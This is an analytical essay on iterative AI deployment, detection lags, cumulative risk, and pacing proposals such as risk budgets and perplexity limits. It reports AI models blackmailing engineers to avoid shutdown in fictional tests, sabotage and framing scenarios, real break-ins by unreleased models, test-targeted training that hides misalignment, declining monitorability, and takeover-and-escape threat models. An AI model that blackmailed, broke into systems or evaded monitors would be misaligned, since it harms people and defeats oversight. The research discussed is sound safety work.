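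Releasing a model can also make the next steps come faster. Mowshowitz thinks ChatGPT mattered mainly as a "starting gun" that set off a huge increase in interest and spending on AI. Alexander notes that the expected date of superintelligence on the forecasting site Metaculus moved from 2043 to 2031 after the advances of that period. That would give safety researchers eight years instead of twenty, though he suspects the forecasters overreacted.

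OpenAI's statement supports slower progress as well as gradual release. It says that "a slower takeoff is easier to make safe" and that the leading developers may at some point need to agree to limit how fast they increase the computing power used to create new models.

### How fast should a risky technology spread?

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that might prove dangerous. Each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster but may have many harmful uses. If it does, a disaster will eventually reveal them, and some of the sectors that have switched will be unable to go back. The more capable the technology has become by then, the greater the damage.

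A sector should switch when

G > μ × λ × η × C.

Here G is the immediate gain from switching and μ is the current probability that the technology is dangerous. If it is dangerous, λ is the rate at which a disaster arrives, η is the chance that the sector can't switch back, and C is the total future cost of being stuck with the technology. As years pass without a disaster, μ falls and more sectors should switch.

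Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with a technology that has a 20 per cent chance of being dangerous. If it is, the disaster arrives after 20 years on average, and half of the sectors using the technology cannot stop using it. The old technology improves by 2 per cent a year, and the new one by either 2.6 or 3.8 per cent. Their formula gives these results.

| Years without disaster | Chance that the technology is dangerous | Sectors that should have switched, at 2.6% growth | Sectors that should have switched, at 3.8% growth |
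|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8.4% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5.3% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3.3% | 78% | 30% |

The best adoption path starts very slowly and speeds up once people are fairly sure the technology is safe. In the long run, society should adopt a faster-improving technology more slowly, because it would do more damage if it proved dangerous, and its future benefits are so large that a short delay hardly reduces them. This result holds only when the possible damage is large compared with the benefits.

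Private companies switch to the technology too early in this model because they ignore some of the harm to other people. They may also switch in the wrong order, starting in sectors where the technology is profitable but dangerous to others. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing its use or banning it in the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

This is a formal case for gradual adoption, but it gives little support to OpenAI's practice of learning through frequent releases, because in the model people learn about the danger as time passes, regardless of how many use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman chose this assumption for simplicity and acknowledge that early use could speed up learning or increase the risk.

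In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, the economist Joshua Gans (2024) assumes the opposite, that people discover harm only by using AI. In his two-period model, the more widely society uses AI in the first period, the more likely it is to find out whether AI is harmful before the second.

Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each period but, if it is harmful, also does damage of 3. The chance that it is harmful is 40 per cent. Using it everywhere in the first period loses 0.2 on average, because the benefit is 1 and the expected damage is 1.2. But society then knows whether AI is harmful. If it can abandon harmful AI, it expects to gain 0.6 in the second period, because there is a 60 per cent chance that AI is safe and worth 1. Leaving aside any preference for earlier benefits, the trial is worth 0.4 overall, so society should adopt AI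 at once despite the expected loss in the first period.

If society can't go back, the same trial is a mistake, because the 40 per cent chance of losing another 2 in the second period turns the overall gain of 0.4 into a loss of 0.4.

A gradual start is best in some cases between these extremes. Suppose society still can't reverse adoption, but the chance of harm is only 30 per cent. Adopting AI everywhere at once is worth 0.2 on average, and waiting until the second period is worth 0.1. Using it at about 58 per cent of full scale first, and expanding only if no harm appears, is worth 0.3. The partial start reveals a good deal about the danger and limits how much of the economy is stuck with AI if it proves harmful.

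Gans's model therefore supports iterative deployment, unlike Acemoglu and Lensman's, as long as people learn mainly from use and can undo a deployment. It also assumes that first-period damage is bearable. The GPT-4o update was close to reversible, because OpenAI could restore the old version in about a day. OpenAI could not have recalled a model whose weights it had published, or a pathogen that someone had made with a model's help.

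## When do the lessons of one release hold for the next?

In Gans's model, gradual release works when people learn from use and can undo their mistakes. Those lessons protect people from the next AI model only if someone recognises the harm soon after it starts and the harm is small enough to repair. The next model also has to be prone to similar faults, and its developer needs time to fix them before release. The released model has to be close to the most capable one in existence, because otherwise people are learning about an old model while a company is already running a stronger one internally.

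Most of these conditions held when OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, then reversed it within days. Fewer would hold for many of the harms that people fear most from AI.

### Three models behind

The detection lag is the time between a release and the moment someone recognises its harm. Suppose a company releases a model every two months, and people take six months to recognise a harm in one of them. By then the company has released three more models. If a fix takes another two months to develop, the fourth successor is the first that can include it. The wait may be longer if the fix has to go into a model's training, which may already have begun.

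If a developer released a model only every six months, there would be just one successor by the time people recognised the harm from one model. But the best score on Epoch's index would usually still have risen by about seven points, so the lesson would be about a model well behind the frontier. To learn about models that resemble the newest ones, people have to recognise harm faster or developers have to make progress more slowly.

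Developers have taken anywhere from days to months to detect problems. OpenAI recognised GPT-4o's flattery in about three days, and the best score usually rises by a tenth of a point in that time. Anthropic took about seven months to find the break-in of January 2026, and the best score usually rises by about 8 points over such a period. It took eleven months to find the gap in its classifiers, long enough for a usual rise of about 13 points.

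Fixing problems also takes time. After Claude Mythos 5 affected real people during a hacking exercise, the UK AI Security Institute paused its riskiest security tests. It was ready to resume most of its testing about two months after it reported the incident, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). By then it had tightened internet access controls, started monitoring tests in real time and reconsidered their design. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in the meantime. The institute could pause its own tests to make these changes, but a company that wants the same amount of time has to delay its next model.

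A scientific study of a model can end after stronger models have appeared, as Anthropic's laboratory trial of biological risk did. Its result is then more useful for judging the newer models if it is alarming than if it is reassuring. If volunteers did much better at dangerous laboratory work with the old model than without one, a more capable successor would probably help them at least as much, unless it had better safeguards. But if the old model gave them little help, the successor might still be dangerous.

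Companies can also learn the wrong lesson if they misjudge how long harm takes to be reported. Suppose a company thinks users report harm within a month of a release, but they take six. If complaints increase in July, it will blame the model it released in June, although the January model caused them. It may then remove a harmless feature and keep the harmful one. *Misspecified Beliefs about Time Lags* (2020), an economics paper, finds that this kind of error has no long-term effect if the decision-maker settles on one course of action, but can cause lasting mistakes if the decision-maker keeps changing course. A company that keeps releasing new models keeps changing course.

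### A disaster that may already be on its way

A long lag also weakens the most basic lesson of a harmless release, that its level of capability is safe. In the simple threshold model, a disaster follows as soon as AI reaches a dangerous level, so every level reached without a disaster counts as safe.

In *Catastrophes, delays, and learning* (2026), the economists Liski and Salanié drop that assumption. In their model, crossing an unknown threshold triggers a catastrophe that happens only after a delay of unknown length, and nobody can observe the trigger. They compare this to skating on thin ice. After the first crack, the ice holds for a while, and the damage depends on how far the skater is from the shore when it breaks.

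Liski and Salanié use the term "legacy of the past" for the chance that earlier actions have already triggered the catastrophe, given that it hasn't happened yet. Let F(c) again be the original probability that the threshold is at or below the current level c, and let A be the original probability that AI would by now have crossed the threshold without the disaster having happened yet. The legacy is then

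A / [1 − F(c) + A].

Suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, the best AI is now at 40, and the delay between crossing the threshold and the disaster follows an exponential distribution with an average of one year. The chance that the threshold was at or below 40 was 40 per cent. If AI rose from 0 to 40 at a steady speed in one year, there was a 14.7 per cent chance of a disaster by now. That leaves a 25.3 per cent chance that AI has crossed the threshold and the disaster is still to come. There was an 85.3 per cent chance of no disaster so far. Since none has happened, the legacy, or the chance that AI has already crossed the threshold, is 25.3 out of 85.3, or about 30 per cent.

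| Time AI took to rise from 0 to 40 | Chance that a disaster is already on its way | The same chance after one more year with no progress and no disaster |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 30% | 13% |
| Four years | 14% | 6% |

If two societies had equally capable AI and equally clean records, the one that got there faster would have twice as much reason to worry that it had already crossed the threshold. Slower progress doesn't change the original 40 per cent chance of crossing the threshold on the way to a capability level of 40. But it makes a disaster more likely to happen before AI reaches that level, when the disaster may do less damage and people can still decide to stop.

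A higher legacy can call for either more caution or less. If the skater would come to the same harm wherever the ice broke, she would gain little by turning back and might as well keep skating while she can. If falling in far from the shore is much worse, she should go back, wait, and venture out again if the ice still holds. Liski and Salanié prove a version of each result. In their pandemic example, the danger is that infections have already triggered a collapse of the health system. A government that cares mainly about the economy lets infections rise further when a collapse is more likely to have been triggered already. One that gives more weight to saving lives imposes a strict lockdown early, then relaxes it as time passes without a collapse.

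The same distinction matters for AI, though Liski and Salanié don't discuss it. A developer that hasn't published a model's weights can limit the damage by restricting access while it waits to see whether harm appears. Liski and Salanié assume a single planner who can decide to turn back, whereas competing AI companies would have to do so together.

### Harm that never becomes an event

Some harms may never arrive as a single disaster that people can recognise and trace to a model. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two ways AI could cause human extinction or permanent ruin. The "decisive" hypothesis is that the cause would be a sudden, large-scale event, such as a takeover by superintelligent AI. The "accumulative" hypothesis is that many smaller disruptions would weaken society until a shock it could once have absorbed caused an irreversible collapse.

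Kasirzadeh illustrates the second hypothesis by imagining the world in 2040. Faked videos and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals break into home digital systems through internet-connected mirrors and refrigerators, and constant surveillance has made people afraid to speak freely. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Kasirzadeh compares this build-up to climate change, in which each emission seems minor but the total does serious damage.

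The damage from each AI release could be tolerable on its own even as the damage from several releases adds up. Suppose companies release a model every two months and society needs two years to repair the damage from each one. At any moment, people would be living with the effects of 12 releases at different stages of repair. A review of only the latest model would miss most of the problem, even if it measured that model's effects perfectly.

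Kasirzadeh's world of 2040 is a thought experiment, and the paper doesn't estimate how likely it is or how much disruption society could bear. Some of the scenario's smaller harms would be easy to notice. Fraud shows up in banks' losses and lost jobs in unemployment figures, so governments could respond before the damage accumulated. The hypothesis is more worrying for harms that nobody measures.

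*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) gives the example of someone who repeatedly asks a chatbot whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each answer is sympathetic and breaks no rule, so a reviewer who read only one would find nothing wrong with it. But over many conversations, the person may find it harder to consider any other explanation.

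Researchers could follow such people for a year, but they would struggle to separate cause from effect. A person might become isolated because of the chatbot or turn to it because they were already isolated. With frequent releases, the chatbot might also run on six different models during the study, so even if the researchers found harm, they might not know which model had caused it or whether the current one still did.

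Li and colleagues present this kind of harm as a hypothesis to test. They also point to studies in which people felt less lonely for a while after using AI companions. Without long-term studies, though, developers can't treat a lack of complaints as evidence that years of use do no harm.

### Failures that allow no second try

Other failures might be obvious but leave nobody to learn from them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argues that people have to get AI alignment right on the "first critical try". He accepts that they can learn a lot from weaker systems first. But if an AI system capable of killing everyone does so, nobody will be left to correct the mistake.

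The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines this argument in *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024). He points out that having to succeed the first time isn't always alarming. Anyone who sips from a new bottle of water might not live to learn from the mistake if it were poisoned, but poisoned bottles are extremely rare. People have also succeeded at very difficult things on the first attempt, such as landing on the moon, by first working in safer conditions that were similar enough to the real thing.

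Lessons from weaker AI models carry over to dangerous ones only if the two are similar enough. Carlsmith focuses on the point at which AI gains a "decisive strategic advantage", roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans if it tried. Until then, people can rely partly on AI being unable to take over, but afterwards their survival depends on AI not choosing to. A model that has behaved well when it had no chance of taking over has never faced that choice, so its good behaviour is weaker evidence than it seems of how a model that could take over would act.

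Developers may not know when they reach this point. Carlsmith adds that there may be no sharp boundary, only a series of AI systems that are each more likely than the last to succeed if they try. He also thinks lessons from weaker models may not hold if an AI actively works against attempts to discover its motives.

Some forms of takeover would leave more time for correction than others. Carlsmith imagines two AI agents that escape from their developers and try to gain power separately. People have a chance to regain control between the escapes if they happen six months apart, but may not if they happen within days of each other. Even a six-month gap doesn't help if people take that long to notice the first escape.

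Optimists reply that because capability is rising gradually, weaker models will reveal related failures early, and developers will have many chances to align AI before any system is powerful enough to take over. Failures have appeared early at least twice. In 2025, researchers found that models from several companies would sometimes blackmail engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. Anthropic had also described, in earlier system cards, the two faults it blames for the break-ins of 2026.

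The second case also shows a limit to the optimists' argument, because the early warning did not prevent the break-ins. A warning from a weaker model is useful only if someone can turn it into a reliable fix.

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* proposes that AI developers prepare to catch and correct a misaligned model, even after release, rather than depend on solving alignment first. It compares them to a child bowling for the first time, who will almost certainly miss without bumpers to keep the ball out of the gutters. Developers can only correct a model if they notice when it misbehaves, but *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that newer models are becoming harder to monitor in many respects, and in some of them faster than expected.

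### Does a fix for one model work on the next?

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic described most current language models as "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about future ones. How reassuring current models' good behaviour is depends on whether the training that produced it also works in new situations and on new models.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Anthropic's Claude 4 models had behaved so badly in the blackmail scenarios, and concluded that a gap in safety training was largely responsible. Nearly all of that training consisted of ordinary conversations. This had been enough when people mostly chatted with the models, but it stopped being enough when people began using them to carry out tasks with tools.

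The team then tried different kinds of extra training on Claude Sonnet 4. They measured how often it misbehaved in three fictional scenarios, where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Amount of text, in tokens | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in similar scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
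| Similar examples in which the AI also reasons about its values | about 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of those examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Examples of an AI advising users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice used less than a twentieth of the text in the largest set of examples and worked just as well. It also carried over better to other situations, and the model trained on it did best overall in Anthropic's broader assessment of misbehaviour, although its training looked very different from the test scenarios. Training directly on scenarios similar to the tests improved the test scores but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without doing much to reduce it.

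They report this problem in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model that Anthropic released. Anthropic had trained it on scenarios like those in the test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from its training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the two Claude 4.6 models. Someone who compared successive releases only on the blackmail test would have wrongly concluded that Anthropic had fully solved the problem.

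Even the better results were incomplete, because when Kutasov and colleagues published their study in May, nobody at Anthropic yet knew about the January break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The improvement they measured may be real, but good results in audits did not mean that the model would behave well outside them.

These experiments mainly test whether a lesson carries over from one situation to another in the same model. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, also tested whether it carries over to larger models. They had AI agents develop training methods against ten known faults, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods significantly reduced the faults. They also worked on a test the agents had not used during development and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

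The agents' best methods also beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours to work on the same problem. If AI can find reliable fixes this quickly, developers may need less time to correct a fault once they recognise it. But researchers already knew how to measure all ten faults, so the results are weaker evidence about faults that first appear in a more capable model, before anyone has built a test for them. A model several times larger may also differ less from the original than a new frontier model does from its predecessor.

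Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside AI models, gave a less hopeful assessment in December 2026. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in a narrow range of situations. The success of the advice training is compatible with this, since the researchers found that method only after more obvious ones had disappointed them. Some lessons carry over, but a developer can't tell which ones without testing them again on the new model.

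### Learning from models that few people can use

The public can learn only from the models it can use, which may be well behind the most capable ones. In November 2026, Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). More than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates told Axios that many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely.

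Mills doesn't name these people or quantify the gap. But some evidence of what unreleased models can do is public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years. Someone who judged the state of AI only by the models on sale would have underestimated it.

Employees and outside researchers have debated whether companies should keep new frontier models for internal use instead of releasing them. Some think the companies should stop training new models altogether. If the strongest models stay inside the companies, the public will keep learning from weaker ones and have less reason to prepare for abilities it hasn't seen. But if the companies release them, people will face models that many of the companies' employees think are unsafe. Iterative deployment works only when developers can safely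 release the models that people most need to learn about.

An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The spokesperson said the company's responsibility starts in training and includes how its own staff use models, and that it may slow down or hold models back even when that is costly. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. But delaying a release doesn't reduce the danger from internal use unless the company also restricts what the model can do internally.

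UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warned in October that risks were appearing earlier, while companies were still developing their models. One of the models that broke into Hugging Face had not been released, so some lessons about new models now come from inside the companies before release. That break-in had a victim outside OpenAI, but when a model misbehaves only on its developer's own computers, others can learn from the failure only if the developer or an outside assessor reports it.

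## What rules would keep the total risk in view?

Outsiders may hear about a failure inside an AI company late or not at all, so rules that control the total risk have to work before anyone gets hurt. Suppose a company releases a model every two months, and each scores two points higher on Epoch's index than the last. A reviewer who compares each model only with its predecessor will see twelve small gains in two years, not the 24-point total. Several possible rules would show her that total or limit it, and AI companies have tried some of them.

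### A limit that stays in place

If the reviewer compares every model with the same fixed baseline, she will see that the twelfth is 24 points better. But to decide when to reject a model, she also needs a limit on absolute risk, set in advance, that applies however small the latest step is.

Anthropic's industry-wide recommendations come close to a rule that would keep the total risk in view. For known types of chemical and biological weapons, they call for each developer to make a strong argument that its models will not make individuals or small teams "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe. The word "significantly" leaves room for small increases to add up, because each of several companies might fairly call its own contribution insignificant.

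A numerical limit would close that gap, but experts disagree widely about the chances of rare disasters. If one team puts the risk from a model at 0.2 per cent and another puts it at 5 per cent, the model passes or fails a limit of 1 per cent depending on which team the company asks. The company could name its assessors in advance and promise to act on the highest estimate. It would then stop more often than necessary, which could put it at a disadvantage to its rivals.

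### Counting from the last full assessment

Google DeepMind counts small changes until they add up to a material one, and Anthropic used to have a similar rule. Under the policy that took effect in May 2025, Anthropic first ran preliminary tests to find out whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to go through a comprehensive assessment. Either of two changes was enough:

- The model did better on automated tests in areas relevant to risk, by an amount equal to at least a fourfold increase in effective compute.
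- Six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and other ways of drawing out a model's abilities had accumulated.

Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with the efficiency of the methods. Tripling both increases effective compute ninefold. Anthropic measured the six months in calendar time because it had no way to measure the improvements themselves. Its Responsible Scaling Officer could also call for a comprehensive assessment at any time.

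If each new model has 50 per cent more effective compute than the last, the third model after an assessment has about 3.4 times the effective compute of the assessed model and the fourth has about 5.1 times, so the fourth needs a full assessment. If the company releases a model every two months, the calendar rule applies sooner, at the third model.

The two conditions protect against risk at different rates of progress. If effective compute grows ninefold in a year, a fourfold increase takes nearly eight months, so the six-month condition is met first. If progress speeds up to 81-fold a year, a fourfold increase takes less than four months, and a company that waited six months would be too late.

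The count restarts after each comprehensive assessment. This is harmless if the assessment tests the model against a fixed capability threshold, as Anthropic's did. If it measured only the change since the last assessment, cumulative risk could still go unnoticed, but over larger steps.

One weakness of the rule was that a model below both triggers needed no further testing. At the usual pace on Epoch's index, a company could gain almost seven points before the six months were up. The rule also required a new assessment but no new safeguard, so it could be only as useful as the assessment. By 2026, Anthropic's test results were often unclear.

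Anthropic's current policy has no preliminary assessment, but one of its thresholds measures change over a longer period. Anthropic will treat AI research as dangerously automated if AI progress reaches twice the fastest pace it has seen over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI. Automation must also plausibly explain much of the increase. A company can't avoid a threshold like this by releasing more often. But more staff or computing power can also speed up progress, and people may argue for months about the cause while the progress continues.

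### Reports on all of a company's models

Anthropic now relies mainly on its Risk Reports, which it promises to publish every three to six months. Unlike a system card, which describes one model at its release, a Risk Report covers the company's models as they stand on a given date. Anthropic says each report will bring together what the models can do, the specific ways they might cause harm and the safeguards in place, and then assess the overall risk. Anthropic will also explain whether it thinks the benefits justify that risk.

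Suppose a company has four models in use, and each has an independent 0.5 per cent chance a year of helping someone cause a disaster. Each model's system card would show a risk of 0.5 per cent, but a report covering all four would show a combined risk of about 2 per cent. Regular reports can also reveal danger that grows without any new release, for instance when criminals find new uses for an old model.

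A report can still come too late to affect a decision, because a company may release several models between one report and the next. And even a timely report doesn't oblige the company to reduce the risk.

Anthropic writes that "the risk to the ecosystem as a whole" is what matters to society, but its reports cover only its own models. METR's pilot study in early 2026 came closer to measuring that wider risk by covering four companies. To add up the risks from different companies, a regulator would have to make them all report in the same terms. Otherwise, if an attacker used models from two companies, both companies might count the attack or both might leave it out.

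### Making the case again

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Anthropic has moved from its fixed AI Safety Levels towards this approach because it can't yet specify which tests will show that a model is dangerous or which safeguards will be sufficient.

Suppose a company argues that a model won't sabotage its research because the model isn't capable of it, monitors would catch it and the model shows no tendency to try. The company has to support all three claims again for the next model. If that model is capable of sabotage, the argument can no longer rely on the first claim, even if test scores rose only slightly. A company can write in a system card that its approach to safety is "largely the same" without checking whether each claim still holds.

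Anthropic expects such arguments to change as models improve. At first, a case against sabotage may be simple and "rely heavily on capability limitations". As the danger becomes harder to rule out, developers will probably need other evidence, such as close monitoring, limits on what models can access inside the company, and tests of whether they tend to deceive people.

Writing a new case for every release would take a lot of work, most of it wasted on minor variants. Anthropic suggests that one analysis could cover a broad category of models. This need not hide gradual change if the analysis specifies in advance where the category ends, for example when a model can complete a certain set of hacking exercises.

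A company can also write a new document without rethinking the risk, because its staff want to release the model and last year's argument is the easiest place to start. Anthropic admits that developers may have very different ideas of what counts as good risk assessment, and says that third parties should ideally decide whose arguments are adequate.

Anthropic expects that AI systems may one day do much of the research behind risk assessments. If those systems are also good at deception, third-party assessors will have to consider whether the systems have manipulated the evidence. A case for a new model that relies heavily on its predecessor's work might then be much less independent than it looks.

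### A budget for added risk

A regulator could also limit the risk that companies add each year, however many models they release. The following figures compare three rules over ten years. They assume that one company uses its whole allowance and that the risks are independent.

| Maximum chance of causing a disaster | Total after ten years with one release a year | Total after ten years with one release a month |
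|---|---|---|
| 1% per release | 9.6% | 70% |
| 1% per year | 9.6% | 9.6% |
| 1% in the first year, then half as much each year | 2.0% | 2.0% |

Under an annual risk budget, a company can't take more risk by dividing its progress into smaller steps. But the total risk allowed still grows every year, and it stays low only if the budget shrinks fast enough. If the budget halves each year, the total stays below 2 per cent however long the rule lasts.

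The budget shrinks so fast that in the tenth year the company may add a risk of only about 0.002 per cent, or one chance in 51,000. Nobody can measure the risk from a frontier model that precisely, so the rule would either stop development or depend on invented numbers.

Even a looser budget would be hard to run. It would have to cover models already in use as well as new ones, and companies would have to share it, because separate allowances would add up. A regulator would have to decide whether a newcomer gets a share and whether a careful company can sell its unused share.

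A budget would be easier to set for something people can already measure, such as capability. A rule might allow the best models to gain no more than seven points a year on Epoch's index. That would be a speed limit on progress, and by late 2026 the heads of the two leading AI companies were both proposing limits of some kind.

### Amodei's case for slowing down

Proposals of this kind are called pacing. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines "pacing the frontier" as moderating when developers in a particular country, or internationally, build AI above a specified level of capability.

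In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI progress. One reason he gives in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to help build its successors. This process, called recursive self-improvement, could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results.

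His other reason is that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but Amodei thinks more capable agents with the same faults could have caused a catastrophe. He worries that within six to twelve months, a group of such agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This resembles the argument about small steps, since the break-in may have been minor only because the models' abilities were still limited.

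Amodei didn't support a pause when others proposed one in 2023. He says the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so using extra time to study their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks current models offer "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it to improve alignment.

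He therefore accepts the central claim of iterative deployment, that people learn from real systems, but thinks they now need more time to learn.

Amodei's plan begins with outside evaluators working inside each company, a step Anthropic committed to immediately. AI companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. This agreement would need government support because some forms of coordination may be illegal. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

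In November he turned to legislation. Amodei (2026) lists five principles in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*:

- requirements to assess risk;
- testing and auditing;
- evaluators embedded in companies;
- speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement;
- pacing the frontier of AI.

He still considers a complete stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

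Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes two further conditions and agrees with both. The first is that federal law should mainly set a minimum, so that states can go further in most areas. The second is that a company that fails to take reasonable care should still be liable for the harm it causes, even if it obeyed the AI law. Such liability could matter for cumulative risk because it would give a company a reason to look for dangers that its required tests leave out. But liability can't make a company pay for a catastrophe that bankrupts it or destroys the courts, so Amodei and Mowshowitz both want regulation as well.

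### What six weeks can buy

Anthropic also chose on its own to delay its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026). It wanted the time to improve security and alignment, and Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December that Anthropic's six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The delay was likely to hold up the whole field by less than six weeks, because Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research in the meantime and its rivals have not promised to wait.

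The estimate is a good reason not to count the delay as much of a slowdown, but the delay may still be useful. If Anthropic's staff use the six weeks to find a hole in their security, the next model will be safer even if it arrives in the same week as a rival's.

As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for research into more capable AI. The wait addresses a danger that release rules can miss, because a model can help build its successor before the public has heard of it. In two weeks, staff could find a fault as obvious as GPT-4o's flattery, but they would probably miss one like the break-in of January 2026, which went unnoticed for months.

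The 14-day wait slows progress least when each model is only a small improvement. Anthropic's researchers can keep using the previous model during the wait, so they lose only the new model's advantage over it. If the new model lets them work 20 per cent faster, the wait sets them back by little more than two days. A company that made larger improvements less often would lose more time per model but would wait less often.

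### Perplexity as a yardstick

OpenAI prefers to limit the level of capability rather than the speed of progress. On 30 November, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. As Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and people's abilities grew.

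OpenAI's suggested measure is perplexity. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), had argued eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers could use it to compare their models and set shared safety standards. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a text, and perplexity measures how well it does this on text it hasn't seen.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A tester gives the model the words "I really like" and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". She does this for each token, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability and averages the results. For n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, this average is

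L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n.

If the model gave "really" a probability of 20 per cent, "like" 50 per cent and "chocolate" 10 per cent, L would be about 1.54. Researchers call L the log-perplexity, or loss, and lower values are better. The perplexity is e^L, here about 4.6, so the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing between 4.6 equally likely words each time.

*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports the following figures from Pachocki's post. The last column converts each figure into the typical probability the model gave the correct token (the geometric mean, e^(−L)).

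| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| A model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | about 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

Small, smooth changes in prediction came with dramatic changes in what the models could do. The model near 0.76 could do mathematics far beyond GPT-4. Nobody knew in advance which abilities would appear at which score, so a limit of 0.70 would be partly a guess about what a model at 0.69 could do.

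OpenAI measured 13 models on the same set of code, taken from its own codebase and kept out of their training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the older rate and less than five months at the newer one. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the way OpenAI measured perplexity may have produced the shape of the curve, and OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small.

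Perplexity has clear advantages for tracking cumulative change. The company can give every model the same test and compare the results with a fixed limit, so it can see a series of small improvements bringing it closer to that limit. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that loss has remained a good measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Researchers can also use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, which might warn a company before it crosses the limit.

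### What perplexity leaves out

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed OpenAI's data and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

The most serious problem with a limit on loss is that loss doesn't measure what a model learns from reinforcement learning, the stage that follows pretraining. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives Kaplan's examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3.

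Such a limit could miss a large cumulative change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar perplexity scores on OpenAI's own curve, although they came out nearly three years apart. On Epoch's index, GPT-5.2 is more than 20 points ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which dates from June 2024.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to estimate how much a limit would slow AI down. For 19 reasoning models with public weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, he related scores on Epoch's index to perplexity and release date. At equal perplexity, scores rose 6.9 points a year, while the best scores among models with public weights rose 13.3 points a year overall. Capability at a fixed perplexity therefore rose about 52 per cent as fast, with a 95 per cent range from 35 to 75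 per cent.

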